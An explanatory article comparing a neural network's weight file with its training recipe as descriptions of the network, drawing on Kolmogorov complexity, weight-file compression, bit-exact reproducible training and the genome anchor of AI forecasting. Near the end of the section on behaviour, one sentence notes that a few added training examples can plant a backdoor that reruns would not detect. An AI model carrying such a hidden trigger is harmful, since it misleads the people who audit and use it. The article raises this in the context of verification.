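# Weights or training recipe: the shortest description of a trained network, and what the genome corresponds to

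## What are the weights, the recipe and the genome anchor?

An artificial neural network is a computer program whose behaviour depends almost entirely on a long list of numbers called weights, or parameters. The program itself is short. It multiplies the input by some of the weights, adds up the products, passes the sums through a simple fixed function, and repeats this layer after layer until it produces an output. People write the program and decide how many weights it has. An automatic procedure called training then finds values for them.

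One can describe a finished network by listing its weights or by giving its training recipe, meaning everything another person would need to run the training again and get the same weights. The two descriptions may differ enormously in length. This matters outside computer science because some forecasters and neuroscientists compare neural networks with the human genome, a compact text from which a brain develops, and the result depends on which description of the network they use.

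### What training does to the weights

Shuvaev, Lachi and colleagues (2024), in *Encoding innate ability through a genomic bottleneck*, trained a small network to recognize handwritten digits. Its input is an image of 28 by 28 pixels, or 784 numbers. These feed 800 intermediate units, which feed ten outputs, one for each digit from 0 to 9. With one weight on every connection, the network has 784 × 800 + 800 × 10 = 635,200 weights.

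Before training, the weights are random and the network picks the right digit about 10% of the time, the same as guessing. Each training step runs some labelled images through the network, measures the error with a formula called the cost function, works out which small change to each weight would lower the cost, and makes all those changes at once. After many such steps, or about 20 passes through the training images, the network got about 98% of unfamiliar images right. Training changed only the weights, so they contain whatever the network learned from the images.

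The recipe for such a network has four ingredients:

- the code, which fixes the architecture (which units connect to which), the cost function and the rule for changing the weights;
- the settings, such as the size of each change, the number of images per step and the number of passes;
- the training data, here the labelled images;
- the random seed, a short number from which a program generates all the pseudorandom numbers that training uses, typically for the starting weights and for the order of the images.

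A short deterministic program can generate pseudorandom numbers that pass statistical tests of randomness, and the same seed always yields the same numbers. The starting weights of the digit network look like noise and fill about 2.5 megabytes in the common 32-bit format, but a seed and a few lines of code regenerate all of them.

### Entropy and the shortest program

Information theory has two measures of how long a description needs to be, and for the same string they can differ by a factor of many millions.

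Claude Shannon introduced entropy in 1948 as a property of a source of messages. If the source emits message $x$ with probability $p(x)$, its entropy in bits is

$$H = \sum_x p(x)\,\log_2 \frac{1}{p(x)}.$$

A fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit per toss, and a source of ten equally likely digits has $\log_2 10 \approx 3.32$ bits per digit. Under the best possible code, messages from a source with entropy $H$ take at least $H$ bits and at most $H + 1$ on average. Grünwald and Vitányi (2008) point out in *Shannon Information and Kolmogorov Complexity* that entropy does not measure the information in an individual message. A source that can send only two messages has an entropy of at most 1 bit, even if each message is a whole library.

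In the 1960s Ray Solomonoff, Andrei Kolmogorov and Gregory Chaitin independently arrived at a measure that belongs to the single object. The Kolmogorov complexity of a string $x$ is the length in bits of the shortest program that prints $x$ and then halts:

$$K(x) = \min\{\,|p| : U(p) = x\,\},$$

where $U$ is a fixed universal computer (one that can run any program) and $|p|$ is the length of the program $p$.

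The digits of π show how far apart the two can be. In an example from *Lecture Notes on Algorithmic Information Theory* (2025), Alice wants to send Bob the first ten billion decimal digits. If she looks only at how often each digit occurs, she finds all ten about equally common and codes each in 4 bits, for a message of 4 × 10¹⁰ bits, or 5 gigabytes. Coding the digits in blocks of three, at 10 bits a block, saves a little. No block size gets her below 3.32 bits per digit. But she could also send a one-line instruction to print the first 10¹⁰ digits of $4(1 - \tfrac13 + \tfrac15 - \tfrac17 + \dots)$, and Bob's computer would do the rest. Grünwald and Vitányi give the general bound: the first $n$ bits of π need a program of some fixed size plus about $\log_2 n + 2\log_2\log_2 n$ bits to specify $n$. For $n$ around ten billion that second part comes to fewer than 50 bits. (This particular series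 converges so slowly that no computer could ever finish the job. Better formulas exist and are hardly longer, but in any case running time plays no part in $K$.)

Mathematicians believe, but have not proved, that every block of digits turns up in π as often as it would in a random sequence, as *Algorithmic Data Analytics, Small Data Matters and Correlation versus Causation* (2013) notes. The high entropy has been measured only on the digits computed so far. *Randomness, Information, and Complexity* (2012) explains the disagreement between the two measures by the fact that $K$ concerns the first $N$ digits, whereas the entropy concerns any $N$ consecutive digits from somewhere in the sequence. Someone who already knows that the sequence is π has no uncertainty about any digit, so for that person the entropy is zero. A measured entropy is an estimate by an observer who lacks this knowledge,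 and it can be far too high. Likewise, a short program may be able to print a file of weights even if a statistical test finds no pattern in it.

### What anyone can know about K

The value of $K(x)$ depends on the computer $U$, but only up to a constant. For example, a Java-to-LISP compiler written in LISP can turn any Java program into a LISP program that prints the same string. For any string, the shortest LISP program can therefore be longer than the shortest Java program by at most roughly the size of that compiler. The same argument works with the languages swapped. The constant hardly matters for a string of many gigabytes, but for a string of a few hundred bytes it can outweigh any other difference in program length, so $K$ is not much use for comparing such short strings.

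No program computes $K(x)$ for every string $x$. Suppose one did. A second program could then use it to go through all strings in order and print the first whose complexity exceeds one million bits. This second program would contain the routine for $K$, a few more instructions and the number one million, say, 50,000 bits in all. But no program that short can print a string whose complexity exceeds one million bits, so the program for $K$ cannot exist.

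We can still bound $K$ from above by exhibiting a program. A program that contains $x$ word for word and prints it always works, so $K(x)$ never exceeds the length of $x$ by more than a small overhead, and any shorter program lowers the bound. Most strings have no description much shorter than this, because there are too few short programs. Fewer than one string in a thousand has a description ten or more bits shorter than itself. But Chaitin proved that any fixed system of axioms has a ceiling $L$ such that it can't prove $K(x) > L$ for any particular string $x$. *Lecture Notes on Algorithmic Information Theory* illustrates this with a guessed ceiling of 5,000 bits for the standard axioms of mathematics. Almost every 6,000-bit string would then have a complexity above 5,000, but nobody could prove this from those axioms for any particular string. So someone who claims that a large weights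 file has a short description can prove it by producing the program, but someone who claims that it has none can only report failed attempts to find one.

The other definition needed is conditional complexity. $K(x|y)$ is the length of the shortest program that outputs $x$ when $y$ is available free of charge. If $y$ is a copy of $x$, it is close to zero. It never exceeds $K(x)$ by more than a constant, since a program can ignore $y$. And, again up to a constant,

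$$K(x) \le K(y) + K(x|y),$$

because one can first produce $y$ and then use it to produce $x$. Put the weights for $x$ and the training data for $y$. If the recipe reproduces the weights exactly, the combined length of the code, the settings and the seed is an upper bound on $K(\text{weights}\,|\,\text{data})$. To bound $K(\text{weights})$ along this route, one has to pay for a description of the data as well.

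Bernstein and Yue (2021), in *Computing the Information Content of Trained Neural Networks*, consider a toy recipe that draws complete sets of weights at random until one classifies every training example correctly. Given a good pseudorandom generator, the seed and the number of the successful draw are enough to describe the resulting network. If a fraction $P$ of all random networks fits the data, then with probability above 99.9% the number of the draw takes at most $\log_2(1/P) + 10$ bits. If one network in a million fits, that is about 30 bits, whether the network has a thousand weights or a billion. Nobody trains this way, and for a hard task $P$ would be so small that the draw number itself would be long. Still, the example supports their more general warning that the number of weights is usually a bad proxy for the information stored in them.

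### The genome and the synapses in bits

The human genome is a text in a four-letter alphabet. The Telomere-to-Telomere Consortium published the first gapless version, complete except for the Y chromosome, in *The complete sequence of a human genome*. It has 3.055 billion base pairs. Each letter takes 2 bits, so the usual round figure of 3 billion base pairs gives 6 × 10⁹ bits, or 750 megabytes. *Lost in translation*, an article on how far people share the same brain architecture, compares this to the content of an old compact disc. The 750 megabytes are the length of a plain listing, which is an upper bound on the genome's Kolmogorov complexity. The true value is lower because DNA contains long repeats.

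Synapses, the contact points through which neurons signal to one another, are far more numerous than neurons and harder to count. The review *Dynamic Control of Synaptic Adhesion and Organizing Molecules in Synaptic Plasticity* gives a figure of hundreds of trillions. Cotra (2020), in *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors*, the source of the genome anchor, uses 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵. Nobody has a precise total, and even the number of neurons is in doubt. Goriely (2024), in *Eighty-six billion and counting*, argues that the familiar figure of 86 billion is poorly founded and that estimates range from 61 to 99 billion. An order of magnitude is enough here.

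If the brain has 10¹⁴ synapses, the genome's 6 × 10⁹ bits come to 0.00006 of a bit per synapse, or about one bit for every 17,000 synapses. With 10¹⁵ synapses, it is one bit for about every 170,000. A list of connections would need much more than one bit per entry, because each entry has to name the neuron at the other end. *A critique of pure learning*, a neuroscientific essay on what AI research could take from animal brains, calculates the size of such a list. Picking one neuron out of 10¹¹ takes $\log_2 10^{11} \approx 37$ bits, so 10¹⁴ connections take 3.7 × 10¹⁵ bits, not counting the strength of each connection. The essay puts the shortfall at six orders of magnitude or more, but at 2 bits per base pair the factor is about 600,000, which is slightly under six orders. Shuvaev and colleagues, who count only the cortex and use rounder numbers, get five to six.

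The shortfall comes from the size of the brain. The worm *C. elegans* has 302 neurons, so a table with one bit for every ordered pair of them has about 90,000 entries. Its genome has roughly 10⁸ base pairs, or 2 × 10⁸ bits, which is about two thousand times the size of that table. A worm could in principle inherit its wiring diagram as a list, but a human could not, even if every base pair in the genome were used for nothing else.

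A human must therefore inherit something like a set of rules that development carries out. A short rule can produce a lot of wiring. "Connect to your four nearest neighbours" lays out a grid of any size, just as one formula yields any number of digits of π. The division doesn't show how much of an adult brain's wiring such rules determine, and how much comes from experience or chance.

### The genome anchor

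Ajeya Cotra wrote her 2020 forecast at Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation, to estimate when somebody could afford the computation to train a "transformative" AI model, one whose many copies would together change the world at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did. She considered six hypotheses, each tied to a biological quantity. Under the genome anchor, the hypothesis about parameter count, a transformative model does about as much arithmetic per second of human-speed work as a human brain and has about as many parameters as the human genome has bytes, 7.5 × 10⁸, with an uncertainty of some three orders of magnitude either way. The intuition is that evolution searched among small genomes, not large brains. GPT-2, a language model that OpenAI released in 2019, has about 1.5 billion parameters, twice the anchor's central figure. Cotra's own estimate for a model built along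 conventional lines centres on 3 × 10¹⁴, some 400,000 times the anchor's figure. She used the parameter count in a formula for the computation that training requires. According to a 2022 summary by Epoch AI, a research group that studies trends in AI, Cotra gave the genome anchor a weight of 10%.

Under the genome anchor hypothesis, the bytes of a genome correspond to the weights of a network. Elsewhere in the same forecast, Cotra treats parameters as broadly analogous to synapses when she estimates how often a conventional network would use each one. The two analogies give parameter counts that differ by a factor of hundreds of thousands. In a third possible analogy, the genome's 750 megabytes correspond to the code and settings of a training run, and place no direct limit on the number of weights the run produces. If a network can be described either by its weights or by a training recipe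 of very different length, which description corresponds to the genome?

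## Why do trained weights look random, and can the recipe reproduce them?

The weights file of a large language model can run to hundreds of gigabytes, so people who store and download such files have good reason to look for patterns that would help compress them. They have found one that saves about a third of the space in the most common format, but pure noise would show the same pattern.

### How far weight files shrink

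A computer stores a weight in a binary form of scientific notation. BF16, the 16-bit format of most recent language models, has one bit for the sign, eight for the exponent, which gives the number's rough size as a power of two, and seven for the mantissa, which holds the digits after the leading 1:

$$\text{weight} = (-1)^{\text{sign}} \times 2^{\,\text{exponent}-127} \times 1.\text{mantissa}.$$

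The older 32-bit format has the same sign and exponent bits but 23 bits of mantissa.

Zhang, Sui and colleagues (2025), in *70% Size, 100% Accuracy*, compressed 15 language models with 7 to 405 billion weights. Their method gives frequent exponents shorter codes and leaves all other bits unchanged. The files shrank to 68% to 72% of their original size, or about 11 bits per weight. The largest, Llama 3.1 405B, went from 812 to 551 gigabytes, and unpacking restored every bit. The exponents had an entropy of about 2.6 bits, because only about 40 of the 256 possible values occurred and a few of those dominated. In a newer set of models, Bravo, Horváth and colleagues (2026), in *NeuralZip*, measured an entropy of 2.7 to 3.3 bits for the exponent, almost exactly 1 for the sign and 6.97 out of 7 for the mantissa.

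*ZipNN* (Hershcovitch, Wood and colleagues, 2024) splits each number into its exponent and the remaining bytes and compresses them separately. The table gives the compressed size as a percentage of the original.

| Model | Format | Whole file | Exponent | Remaining bytes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 | BF16 | 66.4% | 32.8% | 99.9% |
| BLOOM | BF16 | 67.4% | 34.8% | 100% |
| BERT | 32-bit | 83.0% | 32.6% | 99.5%, 100%, 100% |
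| OLMo | 32-bit | 83.1% | 32.5% | 100%, 100%, 100% |
| T5 base | 32-bit | 33.7% | 34.6% | 100%, 0%, 0% |

Compression shrinks the exponent to about a third of its size everywhere. The exponent makes up half of a BF16 number and a quarter of a 32-bit number, so a BF16 file shrinks to about 67% of its original size and a 32-bit file to about 83%. T5 base looks like an exception only because its numbers have zeros in their last two bytes, which usually come from rounding after training. Further training soon makes such files about as hard to compress as the rest. Files in 8-bit formats compress less because their numbers have only four exponent bits. In *To Compress or Not?*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) shrank language models in such a format by no more than 15%.

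The order of the weights in the file hardly affects how well they compress. When Hershcovitch and colleagues shuffled a model's weights at random, compression of the exponents changed by at most 0.05%. Compressors that rely on repeated sequences, such as LZ4 and Snappy, saved nothing. Bravo and colleagues found some structure between neighbouring exponents, but coding four adjacent ones together saved only 0.02 to 0.43 bits per exponent.

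The remaining pattern, that weights tend to be of similar size, also appears in random numbers. If numbers are spread evenly between −1 and 1, half are larger than 0.5 in absolute value, a quarter lie between 0.25 and 0.5, an eighth between 0.125 and 0.25, and so on, so the exponent has an entropy of exactly 2 bits. For numbers from a normal (bell-shaped) distribution, a direct calculation gives about 2.5 bits, consistent with the upper bound of 2.67 that Yang and colleagues derive for this case. A normal distribution also accounts for the missing 0.03 of a bit in the mantissa, because small numbers are slightly more common than large ones within each power of two. A BF16 file of normally distributed noise would therefore take about 10.5 bits per weight. Zhang and colleagues needed between 10.9 and 11.5 for their trained models, so these compressors shrink a trained network slightly less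 than they would shrink noise of a single scale, probably because the typical size of the weights differs from layer to layer.

The exponents are already skewed before training if a network's starting weights come from a normal or uniform distribution. Bravo and colleagues suspect that the optimizer, the rule for changing the weights, causes this skew, but an optimizer can at most preserve it. Their measurements over the first 1,000 training steps fit this reading. The exponent entropy stayed fairly flat with some optimizers and rose in several networks with another, Adam.

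A file compresses much better when a similar file is already available. Hershcovitch and colleagues tested this on three versions of the language model RoBERTa, tuned on tweets to detect irony, offensive language and abuse. Each version alone compresses to about 84% of its size, but the difference between two versions compresses to 56%. This is an example of conditional complexity, since one version has a shorter description when another is given.

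### Where the noise comes from

A compressed file and its decompressor together give an upper bound on the Kolmogorov complexity of the weights. DeMoss, Sapora and colleagues (2024), in *The Complexity Dynamics of Grokking*, explain why this bound is a poor one for neural networks. The weights still contain random information from the initialization and from the random elements of training, and that information dominates the size of the compressed file. No general method can strip it out, because no program can decide for every string whether it is random. (They get bounds 30 to 40 times tighter by discarding detail that barely affects the cost function, but the result is a different set of weights.)

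It is easy to see how the initial noise survives. Training never overwrites a weight; it adds a long series of changes to it:

$$W_{\text{final}} = W_0 + \Delta_1 + \Delta_2 + \dots + \Delta_T .$$

The last digits of a sum depend on the last digits of every term. If a weight starts with 23 random mantissa bits, adding a small correction gives a number whose last bits look just as random, even if the correction is not random.

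The changes also add randomness, because each depends on which examples the step happened to use. Schwartzman (2021) counts the bits this adds in *SGD Through the Lens of Kolmogorov Complexity*. Shuffling $n$ examples picks one of $n!$ possible orders, which takes $\log_2 n!$ bits to specify. For a million examples, that is about 18.5 million bits, or 2.3 megabytes, per pass through the data. Hershcovitch and colleagues saw the effect when they fine-tuned an image classifier. Every weight changed in every pass, though more and more bytes stayed the same as training converged. The exponents changed least and the last bits of the mantissa changed most.

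Schwartzman also proves something that makes the survival of the initial noise more than a plausible story. If the training steps are small enough and the cost function is smooth enough, training is reversible. Anyone who has the final weights and the list of batches (the groups of examples used in each step) can work out the weights before the last step, then those before the step before it, and so on back to the start. The method is absurdly slow, since it tries every possible set of weights, but for Kolmogorov complexity that is irrelevant. It follows that

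$$K(W_{\text{final}} \mid \text{batches}) \ge K(W_0 \mid \text{batches}) - c,$$

where $c$ covers the code for running the steps backwards and the number of steps. If the starting weights came from real coin tosses, the final weights could not have a description much shorter than the record of those tosses, however simple the task. In practice the argument has a soft spot. Computers round, and rounding can merge two different histories into one. Schwartzman has to assume that the smoothness survives limited precision, and grants that this might seem a bit strong.

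But starting weights usually do not come from coin tosses.

### A billion weights from a 32-bit seed

Suppose a program fills a network with a billion 32-bit weights from a normal distribution. The file takes 4 gigabytes. An entropy coder can shorten the exponents, which reduces each weight to about 26.5 bits and the file to about 3.3 gigabytes. Statistical methods can't compress it further, because the signs and mantissas pass tests of randomness and no weight helps to predict the next.

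The program that wrote the file, however, is a few kilobytes long, and its only other input was a 32-bit seed. Running it again with the same seed reproduces the 4 gigabytes exactly. There are $2^{32}$, or about 4.3 billion, possible seeds, so the program could have written at most that many different files. Someone who knows the program but not the seed therefore needs only 32 more bits to specify the file, whereas the entropy coder uses 26.5 billion. That person could recover the seed by trying every possibility and comparing the first few weights each time, but someone who doesn't know the program has little hope of working it out from the file.

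A compressor cannot shrink the leftovers from a seeded generator, even though they have a very short description. DeMoss and colleagues' description of noise as exactly what nobody can compress is therefore too strong for these leftovers. This does not contradict the inequality above, because with pseudorandom starting weights its right-hand side is nearly zero, so it no longer rules anything out.

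The order of the examples can also come from a seed. Storing the shuffled orders for twenty passes through a million examples would take about 46 megabytes, but a generator can produce them all from the same 32-bit seed. Each weight update is then a fixed calculation from the current weights, the batch and the settings. In principle, the code, settings, seed and data determine the final weights down to the last bit.

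### Why the same recipe gives different bits

On real hardware this often fails. Srivastava, Arora and Boneh (2024), in *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism*, ran the same training on three types of GPU, with the same software version and seed and every option for deterministic calculation switched on. The runs still diverged.

Rounding is the main obstacle to reproducing the weights exactly. A floating-point number has a fixed number of digits, so the computer rounds after almost every operation, and the result of a sum can depend on the order in which it adds the terms. Srivastava and colleagues give the example of adding 10.02, 13.162813186645508 and 0.2 in 32-bit arithmetic, then rounding to 16 bits. The result is 23.375 or 23.390625, depending on which two numbers the computer adds first. The true sum lies almost exactly halfway between these results,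 so a tiny error in the 32-bit sum decides which way it rounds.

A GPU spreads the terms of a sum over thousands of threads and combines the partial results, so the sum has no natural order. How the GPU divides the work depends on the number and size of its computing units, and delays in reading memory can change which thread goes first. Each training step starts from the weights that the previous step produced, so a difference in the last bit of a single number carries into all later steps.

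Some discrepancies have nothing to do with order. *Hawkeye* (2026) points to the circuits that NVIDIA's GPUs use to multiply matrices. These accumulate sums in internal formats that the manufacturer documents only in part, so different generations of chip can give different results for the same calculation. Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues (2026), in *OPEN-1B*, list further causes that they met when they tried to make a training run repeatable on any machine:

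- Some processors calculate $a \times b + c$ in one go and round once, while others round after the multiplication and again after the addition.
- Apple's GPUs treat numbers extremely close to zero as exactly zero. NVIDIA's keep them by default.
- Different makers' chips turn the same seed into different random numbers.
- Ordinary data-loading software deals out the examples in a different order when the number of GPUs changes.

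The last two would ruin the billion-weight example above on their own. A seed describes something only when paired with the exact generator that expands it.

### What exact repetition costs

One remedy is to fix everything that could vary between runs. Donaghy and colleagues at Gensyn use a library of operations that add in the same order and round in the same way on every chip. The library also sets the tiny numbers to zero on every chip, because Apple's chips do. *Verde* (2025) describes the same library. A generator calculates the random number at position $i$ directly from the seed and $i$, so the value doesn't depend on which chip requests it. Three more generators, all seeded with constants of the run, fix which source supplies the next document, the order of the files within each source and the order of the documents within each file. Changing the number of GPUs then changes only which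 GPU loads which part of the stream.

With this system they trained Open-1B, a language model with 1.61 billion weights. They published the data, the code and a copy of the weights from every hundredth step, so that anyone with an ordinary computer can rerun a single step and check that every bit matches. Rerunning the whole training on one such machine is infeasible, so they propose that many people each check a few steps.

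Adding numbers in a fixed order is slower, because the chip can't use whichever order is fastest. An alternative is to use a much wider running total. According to *Taming Bitwise Behavior in GPU Kernels with Tensor Core* (2026), 2,098 bits can hold any sum of 64-bit floating-point numbers exactly. The total is then rounded only once, at the end, so the order no longer matters, but the computer has to carry 2,098 bits instead of the usual 64.

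Exact reproducibility seems to be slowing training less than it used to. *CertiSum* (2026) presents a method for training in a 4-bit format that yields the same bits on AMD and NVIDIA GPUs, however the work is split among them, and is often faster than ordinary BF16 training. But 4-bit arithmetic is fast anyway, so a comparison with 4-bit training that doesn't guarantee identical bits would better show how much exactness slows training. Reproducible training has also reached large developers. *Taming Bitwise Behavior in GPU Kernels with Tensor Core* credits DeepSeek-V4, a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, with a training system that is deterministic from end to end. This doesn't guarantee the same bits on different makes of chip, but it is enough for DeepSeek to regenerate its weights from its own recipe.

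The other remedy is to let the chips' results differ and record the corrections. In the method of Srivastava and colleagues, the original trainer calculates in 64 bits and rounds to 32 after each intermediate step. Two GPUs' results will differ in the last of the 64 bits, and rounding usually removes the difference. It fails when the exact value lies so close to the midpoint between two 32-bit numbers that one GPU rounds up and the other down. The trainer therefore logs rounding choices (up, down or none), and whoever repeats the run copies them. Values close to a 32-bit number need no entry, because both GPUs will round to it anyway. With this log, Srivastava and colleagues got identical weights on all three GPU types, both when training the image classifier ResNet-50 (23 million weights) from scratch and when tuning the language model GPT-2 (117 million).

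Such a log is a problem for anyone who wants a short description of the weights. A choice among three options takes up to 1.6 bits, so if the trainer logged one choice per weight per step, the log would outgrow the 32-bit weights after about 20 steps. Srivastava and colleagues shrink the log by raising the threshold below which they record nothing and by packing the entries tightly. They estimate that an earlier scheme, which compares the full weights at every step, would need over 140 times as much storage. Their log could therefore take up to 1/140 of a weights file per step, and at that rate it would be as long as the weights after 140 steps. Training runs often take many thousands. The log serves its purpose of letting an auditor catch a dishonest trainer, but a recipe that includes it may no longer be shorter than the weights.

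The Kolmogorov complexity of the weights can stay small without a log of the roundings. When two chips round differently because their circuits differ, each still follows fixed rules, so a program that imitates the original chip exactly would reproduce its roundings. That program doesn't get longer as training does. Only differences caused by accidents of timing would need an entry in the description. An engineer may find the program hard to write, because manufacturers disclose so little, but its existence is enough to keep $K(\text{weights}\mid\text{data})$ small.

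### Networks stored as seeds

Two constructions skip the difficulty, because they rebuild a network without repeating its training.

The toy recipe of Bernstein and Yue draws random networks until one fits the data, then keeps only the seed and the number of the successful draw. If a fraction $P$ of random networks fits the data, the search takes $1/P$ draws on average. The probability that it takes more than a thousand times the average is below 0.1%. A thousand is about $2^{10}$, which explains the extra 10 bits in their bound of $\log_2(1/P) + 10$.

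The digit network has 635,200 weights and 60,000 training images. Suppose, pessimistically, that a random network guesses each label independently, with a one in ten chance of being right. Then $\log_2(1/P)$ is 60,000 × 3.32, or about 200,000 bits. That is 25 kilobytes, a hundredth of the 2.5 megabytes that the weights take up. It is also exactly the length of a list of the 60,000 labels, so a network found this way need not have learned anything about digits beyond those labels. Random networks seem more likely to compute simple functions, so if the true labels follow a simple rule, $P$ is larger and the description is shorter. Bernstein and Yue show that the typical error on new examples is small when the number of bits is small compared with the number of training examples. Under the pessimistic assumption, the search would take $10^{60{,}000}$ draws, so it can't be run in practice.

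The other construction has actually worked on networks of a respectable size. A genetic algorithm keeps a population of networks, tests them, copies the best and adds a little random noise to every weight of each copy. After $g$ generations a surviving network is

$$\theta_g = \theta_0(\tau_0) + \sigma\,\varepsilon(\tau_1) + \sigma\,\varepsilon(\tau_2) + \dots + \sigma\,\varepsilon(\tau_g),$$

where $\varepsilon(\tau)$ is the full set of pseudorandom noise that a generator produces from the seed $\tau$, and $\sigma$ sets its strength. The list of seeds $\tau_0, \dots, \tau_g$ is a complete description. Such, Madhavan and colleagues (2017) used it in *Deep Neuroevolution* for networks with over four million weights, some of which learned to play Atari video games, and reported compression of up to 10,000-fold. The arithmetic is simple. Four million 32-bit weights take 16 megabytes, and a list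 of 400 seeds of 32 bits takes 1,600 bytes. The list gets longer with every generation but does not depend on the number of weights at all. Rounding causes little trouble either, since each weight is a plain chain of additions that any computer can perform in the same order.

Most of those 32 bits per generation are arbitrary. If the population has 1,000 copies and the program numbers them, identifying the copy that survived takes about 10 bits, so recording the survivors of 400 generations takes 500 bytes. The test scores can therefore contribute at most 10 bits per generation to the final network.

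Neither construction needs the training data to rebuild the network, because the data, or the games, were only needed to find out which seeds to keep. The length of the seed list is therefore a bound on $K(\text{weights})$ itself, not just on $K(\text{weights}\mid\text{data})$. However, few people train large networks by random mutation, because following the gradient of the cost function usually takes far less computation.

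### The same weights or the same behaviour

So far the goal has been to reproduce one particular file bit for bit. Most people who rerun a recipe want a network that does the same job, which is a much weaker requirement.

Some of the information in the digit network's weight file has no effect on what the network computes. The network's 800 intermediate units can be put in any order, as long as their weights move with them, without changing the function (up to rounding, which depends on the order of the sums). An exact description has to single out one of these 800! files, which takes about 6,600 bits that make no difference to any answer, a tiny fraction of the 20 million bits in the file. Bernstein and Yue examined whether such reorderings could explain why networks with huge numbers of weights contain so little information, and concluded that they can't, because in wide networks the number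 of weights grows much faster than the number of bits needed to specify an order.

Much more of the excess comes from the noise itself. Schwartzman points out that a randomly initialized network is a complex object, yet the function it computes may be simple, and compares it to a polynomial of high degree that always comes out as zero. ($x^5 - x$, for instance, is divisible by 5 for every whole number $x$.) DeMoss and colleagues turn this into a definition. They replace "the shortest program that prints these weights" by the shortest program that prints *any* weights whose cost on the data $D$ is close enough:

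$$\min\{\,K(\hat\theta) : |\mathcal{L}(\theta, D) - \mathcal{L}(\hat\theta, D)| < \epsilon\,\}.$$

Here $\theta$ are the original weights, $\mathcal{L}$ is the cost function and $\epsilon$ is the tolerance. Any recipe that reliably reaches a similar cost gives an upper bound on this quantity. The recipe needs a particular seed, a fixed order of addition or a log of roundings only if it must reproduce the exact file.

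Srivastava and colleagues report that networks trained on different GPUs can have similar overall accuracy but give very different predictions for individual inputs. Donaghy and colleagues point out that someone with enough resources could follow the recipe of an open project such as OLMo or Pythia, which publish their data and code, and get a similar model, but couldn't use that model to check that the published weights came from the published data. A few extra training examples are enough to plant a backdoor, a hidden response to some special input, and a rerun with similar average scores would not reveal it.

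## Is the recipe shorter once the training data are counted?

A weight file and a training recipe each put a ceiling on the Kolmogorov complexity of the weights. Write $W$ for the weights and $D$ for the training data, and let bars stand for length in bits. One program contains the weights word for word and prints them, and another reruns the training:

$$K(W) \le |W| + c_1, \qquad K(W) \le |\text{code}| + |D| + |\text{seed}| + c_2 .$$

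The code includes the settings, $|D|$ can be the length of the data after compression, and the constants cover small items such as separators between the pieces. Both bounds hold, so only the lower one matters. A seed takes a few bytes and the code rarely more than a few megabytes, so for a large network the comparison is mainly between the length of the weights and the length of the data.

The recipe bounds the description length of a particular weights file only if the training run can be repeated bit for bit and someone kept the recipe. Programmers can regenerate the build log of ordinary software by building it again, but *The Grand Software Supply Chain of AI Systems* (2026) points out that this doesn't work for training, so the record made at the time of the run is the only reliable account.

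### Games that supply their own data

*Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) describes how DeepMind's program AlphaZero learned chess, shogi (Japanese chess) and Go without any records of human games. The program is given the rules, starts with random weights and plays against itself. Before each move it simulates 800 continuations, using its network to estimate which moves look promising and who is likely to win. After the game, training changes the weights so that the network predicts the result better and gives higher probabilities to the moves that the simulations favoured. The changed network then plays the next games. In chess, training took nine hours, 44 million games and 700,000 steps, and the trained program lost none of its 100 match games against Stockfish, a champion chess program of the time.

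If a game has about 100 moves across both players and each move takes 13 bits, a record of the 44 million games would fill about 7 gigabytes. The recipe doesn't need to include any of it, because the code, the rules and the seed generate the games. Silver and colleagues don't give the number of weights, but *Learning to Play* (2026) describes the network as 20 blocks of the ResNet type. If the blocks have the same dimensions as those of its predecessor AlphaGo Zero (two layers per block and 256 filters of 3 × 3 per layer), they contain 20 × 2 × 256 × 256 × 9, or about 24 million weights, which take up 94 megabytes in 32-bit format. Even if the code took a megabyte, the recipe would be about a hundredth of the size of the weights.

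Adding a second game makes the recipe only slightly longer. Silver and colleagues used the same network design and settings for all three games, apart from the strength of the random noise that makes the program try unusual moves. They trained a separate network for each game, and a network trained for shogi can't play Go well, as *Learning to Play* notes. To produce another 94 megabytes of quite different weights, someone who has the chess recipe needs only the rules of shogi, a way of presenting its board and moves to the network, and one changed number.

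The recipe alone may not reproduce the exact weights that DeepMind obtained. Five thousand chips played games in parallel, always with the latest weights, so chance differences in timing probably decided which version of the network played which game. Recording which of the 700,000 versions played each of the 44 million games would take up to 20 bits a game, or 110 megabytes in total, which is more than the size of the weights. A more efficient log would be shorter. But a run that fixes the order of events needs no log, and there is no reason to expect it to produce a weaker player.

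### Image classifiers

The weights of the digit network take up 2.5 megabytes. Its 60,000 training images take up 47 megabytes at one byte per pixel, or about 10 megabytes after ordinary lossless compression. The weight file is the shorter description by a factor of at least four.

But the size of the data does not depend on the size of the network. With $h$ intermediate units, the network has $794h$ weights. At 15,000 units instead of 800, the weights take up 48 megabytes, slightly more than the uncompressed images. If both are compressed, the weights and images are the same size at between 3,000 and 4,000 units. Beyond that, the recipe is shorter, and adding units barely lengthens it. A network with a billion weights trained on these digits would take up a 4-gigabyte file, but the file's complexity would be little more than 10 megabytes.

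Strassenburg, Tolovski and Rabl (2022) measured this trade-off in *Efficiently Managing Deep Learning Models in a Distributed Environment*, for people who store many versions of a model. They trained existing image classifiers further on small sets of 512 photographs and saved each new version either as a weight file or as a recipe consisting of the code, the software environment, the photographs and a reference to the previous version. The recipe took up to 70% less space than the weights for ResNet-152, but several times more for the much smaller MobileNetV2. The table gives the sizes and the ratio calculated from them.

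| Network | Weight file | Photographs | Photographs ÷ weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| MobileNetV2 | 14.3 MB | 71.6 or 94.3 MB | 5.0 or 6.6 |
| ResNet-18 | 46.8 MB | 71.6 or 94.3 MB | 1.5 or 2.0 |
| ResNet-50 | 102.5 MB | 71.6 or 94.3 MB | 0.7 or 0.9 |
| ResNet-152 | 241.7 MB | 71.6 or 94.3 MB | 0.3 or 0.4 |

These recipes describe only the last step in producing a network. The first version was trained on ImageNet, which has about 1.28 million photographs. The 50,000 photographs in ImageNet's validation set take up 6.3 gigabytes, so at the same average size the training set would take up about 160 gigabytes. For ResNet-152 trained from scratch, the weight file is therefore more than 600 times shorter than the recipe with its training data.

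### Language models

Rogers (2026), in *The human knowledge loophole in the 'bitter lesson' for LLMs*, contrasts language with games, where information is freely available. A developer can generate more examples of what a summary looks like, but people must keep supplying facts and linguistic patterns.

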